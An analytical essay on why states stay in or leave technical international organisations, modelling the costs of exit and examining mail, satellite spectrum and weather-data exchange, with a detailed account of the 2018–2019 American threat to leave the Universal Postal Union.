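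Druzin (2020), in *Can the Liberal Order be Sustained?*, applies the idea of network effects much more widely. He treats the UN, the World Trade Organization and the IMF as networks of states, and proposes that policymakers strengthen these effects to lock countries in. Applied this broadly, however, the idea can't explain why the United States left UNESCO but stayed in the ITU, since nearly every country belongs to both. A large membership creates a network benefit only if each additional member makes the system more useful to the others, and UNESCO's work on schools in one country does not obviously become more useful to that country when another joins.

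In a later article, *How to Destroy the Liberal International Order*, Druzin warns that attempts to isolate China could push it and its partners into building parallel institutions. Dissatisfied countries would then have an alternative to join, and the existing order might unravel quickly. Katz and Shapiro's model partly supports this. When networks are incompatible, more than one outcome can be stable, and a seller can dominate the market because buyers expect it to. A change in expectations could therefore bring down a system that seemed secure. But each buyer in their model chooses only one brand, while a state can belong to two organisations at once, so states could join a new rival without leaving the old organisation.

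### When a state does better to stay

The premises about costs can be put into a single condition. Let *T* be the total yearly benefit of membership, *N* the part that the state could not replace after leaving, and *R* the yearly cost of the agreements that would replace the rest. Let *D* be its dues and *B* the burden of the rules it dislikes. Staying is worth *T* − *D* − *B*, and leaving is worth *T* − *N* − *R*. The state does better to stay if

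*N* + *R* > *D* + *B*.

The total benefit of membership does not determine whether leaving hurts a state. A state may gain enormously from an organisation and still do better to leave if it can get nearly all of that gain cheaply elsewhere. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Small state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit (*T*) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Part it could replace | 5 | 850 |
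| Part it could not replace (*N*) | 15 | 150 |
| Cost of replacement agreements (*R*) | 3 | 60 |
| Dues (*D*) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Largest burden it would accept (*N* + *R* − *D*) | 17.5 | 200 |
| That burden as a share of total benefit | 87.5% | 20% |

The great power would accept a burden of up to 200 million from rules it dislikes, compared with 17.5 million for the small state. But the great power's limit is a much smaller share of what it gains from membership. If the burden equalled a quarter of each state's total benefit, the great power would leave and the small state would stay. Dues hardly matter to either of them. Abolishing the great power's dues would raise its limit only from 200 million to 210 million.

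The gap comes from the assumption that the great power can replace 85 per cent of its benefits and the small state only 25 per cent. There are good reasons to expect such a gap. An organisation with 190 members replaces 17,955 possible bilateral agreements (190 × 189 ÷ 2), but a single departing state needs at most 189 of them. A great power might get most of what it wants from twenty, and its partners would want those agreements too. A small state's partners have less reason to negotiate quickly, and it has fewer diplomats to conduct the talks. The argument that leaving hurts the leaver is therefore weakest for great powers, whose departure would do the most damage.

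A great power that left could also make leaving easier for others. Suppose it founded a rival body, and the small state could replace 14 million of its benefits by joining, instead of 5 million, at the same cost of 3 million. *N* would fall from 15 to 6, and the largest burden the small state would accept would fall from 17.5 million to 8.5 million. The small state might then leave over rules it had put up with for decades.

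The condition also leaves out the option of rejoining, which is easy. A government unsure how much it could replace might therefore leave, find out and come back. This makes a mistaken exit less harmful, and so makes leaving more tempting.

Governments may not do this sum at all. The people whom leaving would hurt, such as exporters and weather forecasters, may have little influence on the minister who decides. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, attributes American withdrawals under both Trump administrations to a "sovereigntist" approach. Such a government may see membership itself as a loss, whatever the rules are. An analyst could add that loss to the right-hand side of the condition. In the example, the great power would then leave, even if it objected to none of the rules, if it valued its freedom from the organisation at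 more than 200 million a year.

The American list of January 2026 left out all five technical bodies, which gives some reason to think that practical losses still mattered. But perhaps nobody in the administration had a strong grievance against them. An analyst who sets the value of sovereignty, or of the irreplaceable benefits, only after seeing what a government did can make the condition fit any decision. Testing the argument requires estimating beforehand what a departing state would lose in mail, frequencies and weather data, and how much of that it could get back.

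## What a departing state would lose in mail, radio spectrum and weather data

If a great power left the UPU, the other members would no longer have a duty to accept its mail. If it left the ITU, it would lose its claim to protection from interference with its satellites. It would lose much less by leaving the World Meteorological Organization, because most of the weather data it needs is open to anyone.

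### How a packet crosses a border

When a shop in Ohio mails a 300-gram packet to a customer in Paraguay, it hands the packet to the US Postal Service. The Postal Service is the American "designated operator", the organisation a government names to carry out its duties under the postal treaties. The Universal Postal Union's 2012 convention gave members six months after each UPU Congress to register their operators. FedEx parcels travel as commercial freight, outside the treaty.

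The US Postal Service prints a label with a thirteen-character code: two letters for the type of service, an eight-digit serial number, a check digit and two letters for the country. The check digit is calculated from the serial number and catches misread labels. A scanner in Asunción can check a label from Ohio because both countries' postal services use the same formula.

The packet also needs a customs declaration of its contents, weight and value. The Postal Service sends these details ahead electronically, so customs officers in Paraguay can decide before the packet lands whether to inspect it. The Postal Service then puts the packet in a bag with other mail for Paraguay and marks the bag with codes for the processing centres at both ends.

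If there is no direct flight, a bag of mail might go through Brazil. The constitution of the Universal Postal Union requires Brazil to let it through and treat it like Brazil's own mail. Brazil's postal service can charge for carrying the bag, but it can't hold it back to get a better price.

Paraguay's post then delivers the packet without requiring another stamp. It bills the Postal Service for terminal dues, the delivery payments that the United States complained about in 2018. Posts have running accounts with each other and can offset what they owe. If the Postal Service owes Paraguay's post $50,000 for a year's mail and Paraguay's post owes it $20,000, a single payment of $30,000 settles both debts.

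### What a great power could rebuild in mail

A state that left the UPU would immediately lose the legal basis for nearly every step in exchanging international mail. According to Channel Futures' *UPU Emergency Meeting Seeks to Stop Trump Administration from Abruptly Ending Int'l*, the UPU's director general, Bishar Hussein, told an emergency congress in 2019 that "the moment any country leaves the treaty, that country does not exist." He warned that American stamps would not be valid for international mail, that the Postal Service would lose the codes for its processing centres, and that the United States would need 191 separate agreements to replace the treaty.

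Hussein ran the organisation the United States was threatening to leave, so he had reason to exaggerate the consequences. But the Postal Service, which supported the threat, also thought it might have to stop serving some countries, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *Questions Remain on International Mail Following USPS Presentation on UPU Withdrawal* (2019). The article also cites a memorandum from the UPU's secretariat, under which American mail would have counted as cargo. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, argued that international mail would not end, because the Postal Service was already negotiating contracts to replace the treaty.

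A departing state could avoid many of the 191 agreements by handing its mail for smaller countries to a friendly member's postal service, which would send it on as its own. Commercial mailers already do this, which is called remailing, to get cheaper rates. But the friendly service would want a margin, and the receiving services might object to delivering a non-member's mail on a member's terms. The departing state would pay more and be less certain that its mail would be delivered.

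Mail can stop quickly when one piece of the arrangement is missing. At the end of August 2025 the United States ended its duty exemption for packages worth up to $800, before most foreign posts had a way to collect the duty. By the UPU's count, 88 postal operators suspended some or all of their services to the United States, and mail traffic to the country fell by about four fifths. Several large posts resumed within two months, once they had arranged to get the duty to American customs. This disruption came from a change in customs rules while the United States was still a UPU member. A departing state would have to replace the customs arrangements and most of the others at once, although it would have a year's notice to prepare.

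Private carriers are another substitute. Businesses and other interested parties told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that FedEx and UPS may have become more competitive as posts raised their international prices. Express companies have their own aircraft, tracking systems and customs brokers, none of which depends on the UPU. They work well for sending a $200 pair of shoes, but poorly for sending a birthday card or a legal notice to a village in Bolivia. The GAO also found that the Postal Service's international volume had fallen substantially since 2017, so the United States probably has less to lose in mail than when it threatened to leave.

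A great power that left the Universal Postal Union would face weeks or months of disruption, then could expect fairly normal service with its main trading partners, because their exporters would want it as much as its own would. The lasting harm would be to cheap letters and packets sent to small countries, and to people who can't afford a courier. Most finance ministries could accept those losses.

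### How a satellite gets its frequencies

Under the ITU's rules, radio interference is *harmful* if it endangers a safety service, such as aircraft navigation, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service that is operating according to the regulations. The requirement to follow the regulations matters for a departing state, because a service operating outside them has no claim to their protection.

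The regulations divide the spectrum from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz into bands and allocate each band to one or more of about forty kinds of service. Within a band, some services have primary status and others may be secondary. A secondary service must not cause harmful interference to the primary ones and can't claim protection from interference by them.

Orbital positions are also scarce. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. If satellites on the same frequencies have to be two degrees apart so that small dishes can receive one without interference from the next, the circle has room for only 180, and many of those positions are over empty ocean.

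A satellite company can't apply to the ITU itself. Its national administration, usually the telecommunications regulator, has to file on its behalf. A guide by the ITU sets out the procedure as it stood after the 2015 world radio conference, and later conferences may have changed some of the time limits. For a typical satellite of this kind, it works as follows:

1. **Filing.** The administration sends the satellite's planned orbit, frequencies and other technical details to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which publishes them for the other members.
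2. **Coordination.** The Bureau identifies administrations whose systems the new satellite might affect. They have four months to agree or to object with technical data, and in several kinds of case the Bureau treats silence as a sign that a country is unaffected. The two sides then look for a way to share, such as lower power or a narrower beam.
3. **Notification.** No more than three years before the satellite enters service, the administration notifies the Bureau of the frequencies it will use. The Bureau checks them against the allocation table and the results of coordination.
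4. **Recording.** If the finding is favourable, the Bureau enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. If it is unfavourable, the Bureau normally returns the notice, though it can record some assignments subject to conditions.

The administration has seven years from its first filing to bring the frequencies into use. For a satellite in the 36,000-kilometre orbit, bringing them into use means keeping a working spacecraft in position for ninety days in a row. The deadline makes it harder for a country to hoard positions for satellites it never builds.

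SATRC (2025), a council of South Asian telecommunications regulators, describes the register as the definitive repository of frequency assignments that conform to the regulations. A favourable entry gives an operator international recognition, which the ITU defines to mean that other administrations must take the assignment into account when making their own, to avoid harmful interference. In most bands the system is first come, first served. If France files in January and Brazil in March for overlapping frequencies, Brazil has to coordinate with France, although France must make a serious effort to accommodate Brazil. In some other bands, members have reserved an orbital position and frequencies for every country, including those with no satellite yet.

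The Radio Regulations Board deals with disputes that administrations and the Bureau can't settle. Its twelve part-time members, elected by the Plenipotentiary Conference, approve the detailed rules that the Bureau applies, hear appeals against its decisions and consider complaints of harmful interference. They can't fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. In 2024, after complaints from Ukraine, France, Sweden and other European countries, the Board found that interference with their satellites appeared to come from ground stations in Russia, and called on Russia to stop it. A great power can therefore ignore the regulations while remaining in the ITU, and membership does not protect its neighbours from deliberate jamming.

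### Whether physics would force a non-member to coordinate

A departing state's satellites would still be transmitting the day after it left. Its telephone and internet traffic would also continue, because it runs on commercial contracts and the ITU's constitution lets members set their own terms for traffic with a non-member. The state would lose its right to file for new satellites, and its claim to recognition for existing ones would be doubtful, since that recognition depends on the treaty it had left. No state with a large satellite fleet has ever left, so it is unclear what the Bureau would do with the old entries.

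A state that left the ITU would still have strong practical reasons to coordinate. If an American satellite and a Brazilian one used the same frequencies over the same part of South America, customers of both would lose service. The two governments would want to talk whether or not either belonged to the ITU, and the ITU's regulations allow bilateral arrangements. A non-member could also learn whom it needed to talk to from the filings that the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau publishes.

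But interference can be one-sided. A satellite 550 kilometres up is about 65 times closer to the ground than one at 36,000 kilometres. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the lower satellite's signal arrives about 4,200 times stronger if the two transmit with equal power and similar antennas. When the lower satellite crosses a dish's line of sight to the higher one, it could drown out the higher satellite's signal and receive very little interference in return. The regulations therefore limit the power of low-satellite systems. A departing state with thousands of low satellites could ignore the limits, and its neighbours would then need its cooperation in those bands more than it needed theirs.

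Physical constraints would therefore still make a fair amount of coordination necessary, but they would not determine which party had to adjust its plans. Within the ITU, that depends on who filed first, which the register records. Outside it, the departing state would have to rely on its bargaining power in each case, and a member that filed later would have no treaty duty to avoid interfering with its satellites. This uncertainty would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to spend several hundred million dollars on a satellite with a working life of fifteen years. The company also needs permission from regulators in each foreign market where it sells its service, and they could reasonably ask whether its frequencies had international recognition.

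Commercial operators could get round this because another country's administration can file on their behalf. SpaceX, an American company, has used Norwegian filings for part of its Starlink network, and American operators could do this more often if the United States left. But Norway would then carry the legal responsibility and could attach conditions. The Pentagon would presumably dislike asking a foreign regulator to protect its satellites.

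Leaving the ITU could also do damage that rejoining would not repair. A state can return by declaration, but other countries would have continued filing while it was away. If its new satellite filings had to queue behind theirs, it would lose several years' priority, which is the main thing of value in the queue. A trial exit is therefore less attractive from the ITU than from the UPU, where a returning member's letters would be handled as before.

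### Why weather forecasts need foreign observations

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Forecasters make this estimate by correcting the model's forecast from a few hours earlier with new measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, a process called *data assimilation*. If the estimate is wrong over the Pacific on Monday, the forecast for North America will be wrong later in the week. A storm moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 6,000 kilometres in five days, so a five-day forecast needs observations from much further away than a forecast for tomorrow.

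The observations used to travel mainly over the Global Telecommunication System, a set of dedicated links between national weather centres. The WMO added a searchable catalogue in 2007 and is now moving to a successor called WIS2, which works more like the rest of the internet. A weather service puts its observations on a server and sends out a short notice announcing them. Some members run computers for all of them that pass the notice to subscribers and keep copies of the most important data for download.

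The data policy that the WMO (2021) adopted has two tiers. Members "shall" provide *core data*, which includes observations from a basic worldwide network of stations, the satellite data that forecast models need and the output of designated global models. Core data must be "free and unrestricted", so anyone can use it and pass it on without payment or conditions. Members "should" provide *recommended data*, such as observations from denser regional networks, and can attach conditions to its use.

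The obligation is weaker than the word "shall" suggests. The resolution acknowledges that governments that have done their utmost to comply have the right to decide how, and to what extent, they share their data. It adds that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained".

Members would find it very hard to keep free and unrestricted data from a former member. If the French weather service publishes a balloon measurement that anyone may copy, it can't stop a non-member from copying it. Members could change the policy to restrict such data, but that would harm their own researchers and companies. They could also withhold recommended data from the former member, but that data is less essential. Much of the most valuable data is also exchanged under separate agreements. The United States and EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency, have their own agreements to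 divide the polar orbits and share the results, and these would survive an American exit from the WMO.

A rival organization would struggle to build a second worldwide weather-observing network, but a departing state wouldn't need one if it could keep using the existing network.

### How much forecasts suffer when data are missing

The best estimates of how losing weather data would affect forecasts come from experiments that re-run past forecasts with some observations left out. McNally (2012), in *Observing System Experiments to Assess the Impact of Possible Future Degradation*, did this for the winter of 2009–2010 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that runs one of the leading global models. Polar satellites pass close to both poles and observe nearly the whole planet as it turns beneath them. McNally compared a baseline of one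 American and one European polar satellite, each simulated from instruments already in orbit, with runs that left out one or both.

Without either satellite, forecasts for Europe and North America lost about 10 per cent of their skill, or up to twelve hours of useful warning three to five days ahead. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has fewer ground stations and balloons, lost around 30 per cent, or about a day. Forecasting had gained about one day of useful skill per decade, so these losses would undo roughly five years of progress for Europe and North America and ten for the Southern Hemisphere.

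Losing only one satellite did much less harm, because the other could largely replace it, except in North America. Forecasts there lost almost nothing without the American satellite as long as the European one remained, but were clearly worse without the European one. The United States therefore depended more on Europe's satellite than on its own to forecast its weather. The probable reason, according to McNally, is that the European satellite passed over the North Pacific, upwind of North America, late in each twelve-hour collection period, when observations have the most influence.

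The same pattern appeared in forecasts of a snowstorm that hit Washington in December 2009. The model gave an extremely good warning three days ahead with both satellites, still did rather well with only the European one, and gave no warning at that range with neither. Single storms are weak evidence, though. A snowfall in northern Europe that winter was about equally predictable in every run, and even the run without polar satellites gave some good indication of the Atlantic storm Xynthia. In another ECMWF experiment, *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, the model without polar satellites predicted that the 2012 hurricane would stay well out to sea and come ashore in Maine a day late. It would have given no useful guidance four or five days ahead that Sandy would hit New Jersey.

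All these figures depend on how researchers measure error. Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan (2019), in *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, left out balloons, aircraft reports and other conventional observations and examined twelve-hour forecasts of high-altitude wind in the Northern Hemisphere. Errors grew by 8 per cent when measured against balloon readings and by more than 40 per cent against ECMWF's operational estimate of the atmosphere, but appeared to shrink by 12 per cent against each experiment's own estimate. These differences mostly fade after three or four days, so McNally's figures for that range are more trustworthy than his first-day figures.

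None of these experiments simulates a state that loses every foreign observation. McNally's runs kept data from balloons, ships, aircraft and geostationary satellites, regardless of which country supplied it, so a complete cut-off would do more damage than he found. It is also much less likely than the loss of a satellite or two.

The losses other members would suffer are easier to observe, because great powers have reduced their contributions without leaving. In January 2015 Russia cut its weather-balloon launches from two a day to one to save money. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) reports that ECMWF and the WMO both protested, and that ECMWF's experiments showed a significant effect on forecasts. After the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of staff at the American weather and ocean agency in 2025, American balloon data fell by about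 10 per cent, according to The Standard's *US climate cuts hurting global science*.

European governments responded by preparing to manage with less American data. Norway set aside $2 million to store copies of it, and Denmark's weather service began looking for alternatives, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe is breaking its reliance on American science* (2025). So far they have had little need for these preparations. In January 2026 the head of ECMWF called the United States "still a reliable supplier" and said the announced cuts had had no operational effect, according to AFP's *US cuts in funding risk climate research 'blind' spots* (2026). ECMWF has also widened its choice of suppliers by using infrared measurements from the Chinese satellite FY-3E, which it began doing in June 2026, according to its *New observations April* (2026).

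### Which benefits the other members could withhold

Taiwan has had no seat in any of the three bodies since 1972, but it has kept much of the benefit of each, usually with a partner's help. Its post still exchanges mail with most of the world. Its largest telecommunications company shares satellites with a Singaporean company, at an orbital position that Singapore filed. Its weather service runs forecast models on foreign observations. Taiwan is only a rough guide to what a departing state would lose, because the bodies' members treat it as part of China and not as a state that left, and some of its partners have political reasons to help.

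A great power would have more to offer such partners than Taiwan does, but also more to protect, particularly in orbit. The irreplaceable part of the benefit (*N* in the earlier condition for staying) is probably largest for frequencies and orbits, smaller for mail, and close to zero for weather data as long as the others keep sharing openly. Fear of losing data therefore can't be the main reason great powers stay in the WMO.

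In the table, excludability means the other members' ability to withhold the benefit from a great power that has left. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Service | Excludability | Ease of replacement | How much the others depend on the great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | **Medium.** The duty to accept its mail ends, but most trading partners would want to restore service | **Medium.** Main routes and valuable parcels within months; cheap letters to small countries slowly or never | **Medium to high.** Their exporters and families need its addresses |
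| Frequencies and orbits | **High** for recognition and priority, **low** for the physical ability to transmit | **Low.** No rival register exists, though companies could file through another country | **High.** They can't protect their own satellites without its restraint |
| Weather data | **Low.** Core data is open to anyone | **High** for access to the data, because it would continue; **low** if the others stopped observing or sharing | **High**, but falling where other countries' satellites can fill the gap |

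## The American threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, 2018–2019

The United States came within a week of leaving the UPU, which would have tested these estimates for mail. Its notice of withdrawal was due to take effect on 17 October 2019. It revoked the notice in a letter dated 10 October, after the other members had agreed to let it set its own charges for delivering small packets from abroad. Leaving may have been too damaging even for the United States, or a large importer may be able to get its way by threatening to leave.

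### How terminal dues worked

Until 1969, each UPU member's post kept the postage it collected and delivered foreign mail free. This was fair enough when the letters going each way roughly balanced, but not for a country that received much more than it sent. In 1969 the UPU introduced *terminal dues*, which the postal operator that sends international letters and small packets of up to 2 kilograms pays to the operator that delivers them. Heavier parcels have their own charges, and private carriers can't use the terminal dues rates directly.

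Members set the dues by majority vote, according to *Terminal Dues in the Age of Ecommerce* (2015), a study by the US Postal Service's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. They did not originally intend the dues to match the cost of delivery. One aim was to keep poor countries in a single worldwide network, so their posts generally paid less than rich countries' posts. Posts also paid up to 20 per cent on top of the dues into a fund that helps developing countries maintain their networks.

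Terminal dues combine a charge per item with a charge per kilogram. In 2016 the US Postal Service was due to pay Norway's post about 34 cents an item plus $2.65 a kilogram, or 39 cents for a 20-gram letter. Postage for the same letter within Norway was $1.32. Terminal dues are usually set on the assumption that processing and delivery cost 70 per cent of domestic postage, which would be 92 cents for this letter. On that assumption, Norway's post lost 53 cents on every such letter from the United States. The UPU capped the dues that countries with expensive postage could charge, which benefited American mailers.

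The system came under strain when online shops began to send goods by letter post. A packet costs more to sort and deliver than a letter, but until 2018 the same rates of dues applied to both. According to GAO's *International Mail* (2017), the volume of terminal dues mail entering the United States grew by 86 per cent between fiscal years 2012 and 2016, largely because of online shopping.

The members had made cost-based dues their long-term goal in 1999, but in 2015 the lower-paying group still included 140 countries, among them China and Russia. At the Istanbul Congress of 2016, the members agreed to price small packets separately from letters from January 2018. They also gave industrialised countries increases above inflation, according to the Lexington Institute's *Needed International Mail Reforms Inch Forward* (2017). The Istanbul rates were to last until the end of 2021. A government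 that disliked them could raise the matter at the next regular Congress, due in 2020, but new rates usually take effect about eighteen months after a Congress, so it could expect no change before 2022.

### A packet from China and a packet from Ohio

In April 2017, a postal operator in the UPU country group that included China paid the US Postal Service between $1.13 and $1.87 to deliver a 10-ounce packet (about 280 grams). The GAO compared this with published American postage for the same weight. The table adds two calculations based on the GAO's figures.

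| 10-ounce packet, April 2017 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal dues | $1.13 | $1.87 |
| Terminal dues plus surcharges for tracking and other features | $2.09 | $3.24 |
| US domestic postage | $1.61 | $3.46 |
| 70 per cent of US domestic postage | $1.13 | $2.42 |

Whether the dues covered the cost of delivering a foreign packet depends on which domestic rate is the right comparison. The lowest dues equalled 70 per cent of the lowest domestic rate, which is the share usually assumed to cover delivery. Measured against the highest domestic rate, they fell $1.29 short. All the domestic services also included tracking, and most took two or three days, whereas a packet sent at the basic dues had no tracking and could take three weeks from some countries.

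Terminal dues are only part of what a Chinese seller pays, because China's postal service also has to collect the packet and fly it across the Pacific. The total could still be low. In August 2015 an employee of the USPS Office of Inspector General bought five small items from a Chinese website and paid $8.00 for shipping, or $1.60 each. A small American shop would have paid between $2.04 and $2.22 to mail each of them within the United States. The Chinese packets took 10 to 15 days to reach Washington. Five purchases are too few to show what shipping typically cost, and some sellers may have included part of the shipping cost in the price of the goods.

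The advantage was largest for light, cheap goods that buyers did not need quickly. Private carriers competed successfully for heavier or more valuable goods by offering speed and tracking.

The US Postal Service had also found a partial remedy within the UPU. In 2010 it agreed with China's post on a tracked service called ePacket, at a price above terminal dues. The inspector general calculated that the Postal Service still lost $1.10 on each ePacket in 2012, though the Postal Service later estimated that the product covered its costs. Terminal dues limited what it could get even from separate agreements like this one, because China's post could always go back to the cheaper UPU rate.

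### What the United States complained of

President Trump set out the American complaint in a memorandum of 23 August 2018, published in the Federal Register as *Modernizing the Monetary Reimbursement Model for the Delivery of Goods* (2018). He objected that foreign posts often paid less than it cost to deliver their mail in the United States. The low rates for posts, he said, put private carriers at a disadvantage and encouraged people to ship goods from countries with artificially low dues. He also wanted posts to send electronic customs data for 90 per cent of mail containing goods, so that American officials could find more illegal opioids.

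Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, led the campaign. He claimed that the US Postal Service could save up to $500 million a year, according to AFP's *US to stay in global postal union after reform deal reached* (2019). Larson's *Global postal agency warns of 'total disruption' if US pulls out* (2019) gave the American estimate as $300 million to $500 million. Official measurements of the Postal Service's losses are much lower.

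| Source | What it measures | Fiscal years | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS Office of Inspector General | Inbound letters and small packets at UPU rates | 2014 | $75 million |
| GAO (2017) | All inbound terminal dues mail | 2012 | $66 million |
| GAO (2017) | All inbound terminal dues mail | 2016 | $135 million |
| Postal Regulatory Commission | Inbound letter post | Average of 2017–2019 | $128 million |

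The last figure comes from a letter by the Postal Regulatory Commission, the Postal Service's regulator. GAO's *International Mail* (2024) reprints the letter. The commission put the loss at $382.67 million over the three years. Navarro's $500 million is nearly four times the yearly average.

Navarro may instead have been counting the extra postage that foreign mailers would have paid at American prices. Spread over the 578 million items of all kinds that arrived from abroad in the 2019 fiscal year, his $500 million comes to about 87 cents each. In the GAO's example, terminal dues fell short of domestic postage by 48 cents to $1.59. His figure is therefore plausible as an estimate of the extra postage, but it overstates what foreign mail cost the Postal Service.

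The official losses also cover only inbound mail. The Postal Service made money on outbound mail, partly because it paid countries like Norway so little to deliver it. In the 2014 fiscal year it lost $75 million on inbound mail and made $119 million on outbound mail, a net gain of $44 million. The GAO found that its net revenue from terminal dues mail grew between 2012 and 2016, even as the inbound losses doubled. The Postal Service had a growing problem with small packets, but the dues system as a whole remained profitable for it.

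### Why developing countries paid less

Developing countries had a good argument for low rates. If Malawi's post paid close to American postage for each item, it would have to charge its customers more than most could afford. Malawi sends too little mail for the difference to matter to the US Postal Service, and Americans with relatives or customers there also benefit from the mail service.

This argument is much weaker for China, which had the world's second-largest economy and a huge export trade in small packets. The GAO traced the Postal Service's losses mainly to China. According to Larson, a Chinese representative at the 2019 negotiations conceded that the system had some problems and needed reform, but asked for a "balanced" solution. South Africa's communications minister agreed that the system didn't work for every country.

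American consumers also gained from cheap shipping, and some American companies relied on low dues to send their own goods abroad. Small retailers selling the same things as Chinese websites lost the most. The inspector general's study quotes press reports of a merchant who bought toy boats for $14 and sold them for $35, until Chinese sites offered them for $18 including shipping. The study adds that brand, speed and ease of returns also affect sales, and nobody had measured how much of the harm came from terminal dues.

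### A year of preparations

Trump wrote in his August 2018 memorandum that the United States intended to keep participating fully in the UPU and contributing to its budget. He did not threaten to leave, but said he would consider "any appropriate actions" if a special Congress in Ethiopia the next month failed to satisfy him. Members had already planned that meeting for 3 to 7 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universal Postal Union to Convene an Extraordinary Congress*. The meeting did not produce the reforms he wanted.

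The UPU received the American notice of withdrawal on 17 October. The White House announced that by 1 January 2020 the United States would adopt *self-declared rates*, which are delivery charges that the receiving country sets itself in place of terminal dues. The final agreement limits these rates, but Trump was proposing to act alone if necessary. The State Department would spend the year of notice seeking agreements with other governments, and if it succeeded, the United States would stay.

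The US Postal Service had to prepare for the United States either leaving the union or staying. In June 2019, four months before the deadline, it could not yet tell mailers which countries it might stop serving. Mailing Systems Technology reported that the Postal Service hoped to have a list by August or September, which would have left businesses little time before Christmas. According to CEP-Research, the Postal Service later emailed some large shippers that their discounted rates would end on 1 October unless they heard otherwise, but the Postal Service declined to confirm this publicly.

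Other people worried about groups that had nothing to do with Chinese packets. Mailing companies warned that soldiers abroad might not get their Thanksgiving and Christmas mail (Bolen, *Troops’ Mail at Risk If U.S. Leaves International Postal Pact*). County officials didn't know whether soldiers and other Americans overseas could vote by post (National Association of Counties, *Compromise ensures U.S. remains in the Universal Postal Union*). A logistics consultant predicted that postal rates from the biggest exporting countries would rise by at least 300 per cent (FreightWaves, *US to leave global postal union next month*). He was helping companies plan for an exit, so he had some interest in a dramatic forecast.

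Navarro told the Geneva meeting that he had spent eleven months preparing for a "seamless exit". The Postal Service's warnings suggest that leaving would not have been seamless. But a government can leave before it is ready, and the notice Trump had given would take effect automatically unless the United States revoked it.

### The vote in Geneva

The UPU needed the consent of two thirds of its 192 members, or 128, to call another special Congress. It had received exactly 128 valid ballots in favour when it announced the result. The Congress opened in Geneva on 24 September 2019, a little over three weeks before the deadline.

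Navarro told delegates that he preferred to let every member set its own rates immediately, but would also accept a slower change for other countries if the United States could start at once. He opposed another proposal, which would have kept limits on what posts could charge (Keaten, 2019, *Higher U.S.-International Postal Rates Loom Before Christmas*).

Delegates considered Option B, immediate self-declared rates for all, first because the rules required them to start with the most radical proposal. The UPU reported that they rejected it in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions. It would have passed if eleven opponents had switched sides. The United States had lost its first choice, but many other countries had voted for it. Navarro had named Canada, Norway and Brazil among the countries that were also losing money.

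The next day the Congress adopted a compromise, Option V, by acclamation. The United States, China and a group of European countries had worked out the terms, which about thirty countries then discussed and amended, according to *U.S. to remain in the Universal Postal Union*, an account by the American letter carriers' union, NALC.

The UPU (2019) announced that countries that had received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post in 2018 could set their own rates for bulky letters and small packets from 1 July 2020. Other countries could begin in 2021 and raise their rates in stages. If one country applied self-declared rates to another's mail, the other could do the same in return. According to the UPU's *Factsheet* (2019), the agreement tied the rates to domestic postage, limited yearly increases, and included separate protections for developing countries that send little mail. These protections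 addressed Malawi's objection but did not extend to China.

In a letter of 10 October, quoted in the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019), the United States stated that its withdrawal "shall not take effect". Five days later Hussein, the UPU's director general, displayed the letter at the White House.

### What the United States gave up

The United States got its second choice. It accepted a start date of July 2020, six months after its own deadline, and let other countries raise their charges on American mail in return.

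The United States may also have paid money as part of the deal. According to PYMNTS's *US Can Set Inbound Postage Rates; Will Remain In Global Union*, it agreed to contribute to a voluntary UPU fund for security and staff pensions, but the report gives no amount. The report isn't reliable on every detail, since it describes the decision as a majority vote when the UPU recorded acclamation. The UPU's announcements of the deal and of the revocation don't mention a payment. In *Postmaster General Statement on the Universal Postal Union Agreement*, Brennan (2019), then head of the US Postal Service, wrote that the outcome would let the Postal Service support better customs data and postal security abroad. This fits a contribution for security but doesn't confirm one for pensions. The payment is therefore likely but only partly corroborated, and without an amount it can't be compared with what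 the United States gained.

### Rates and volumes after 2020

The US Postal Service introduced its own rates on 1 July 2020. They were substantially higher than the regular terminal dues, and fewer packets came by post. The table uses the GAO's figures for fiscal years, which end in September. The surplus is the Postal Service's revenue from all inbound and outbound international mail, minus its costs.

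| Fiscal year | Inbound items (millions) | Inbound revenue ($ millions) | Surplus on all international mail ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 659 | 966 | 710 |
| 2018 | 638 | 1,124 | 595 |
| 2019 | 578 | 1,145 | 432 |
| 2020 | 497 | 1,113 | 469 |
| 2021 | 214 | 869 | 627 |
| 2022 | 171 | 677 | 411 |

Between 2019 and 2022, average revenue per inbound item doubled from $1.98 to $3.97, while the number of items fell by 70 per cent. The average probably rose partly because the cheapest packets disappeared. The surplus rose by about $158 million in the first full year of the new rates, then dropped below its 2019 level. Navarro's saving of $500 million a year does not appear in these results, although they might have been worse under the old rates.

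The pandemic makes it hard to know how much of the fall in volume came from the new charges. Postal Service officials called self-declared rates the main cause, but the Postal Regulatory Commission argued that nobody could separate their effect from that of travel restrictions, new customs rules and a shift to other shipping methods. The timing partly supports the officials' view. Travel restrictions affected more than half of the 2020 fiscal year, yet inbound volume fell by only 14 per cent. It then fell by 57 per cent in the 2021 fiscal year, when the new rates applied throughout.

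Many of the goods still reached the United States by another route. Exporters shipped them in bulk as air cargo, cleared them through customs, and handed them to the Postal Service as domestic mail. The GAO reported that this traffic grew between 2020 and 2022. The Postal Service was better off because it earned domestic postage on these packets, but an American shop might still face the same Chinese competitor.

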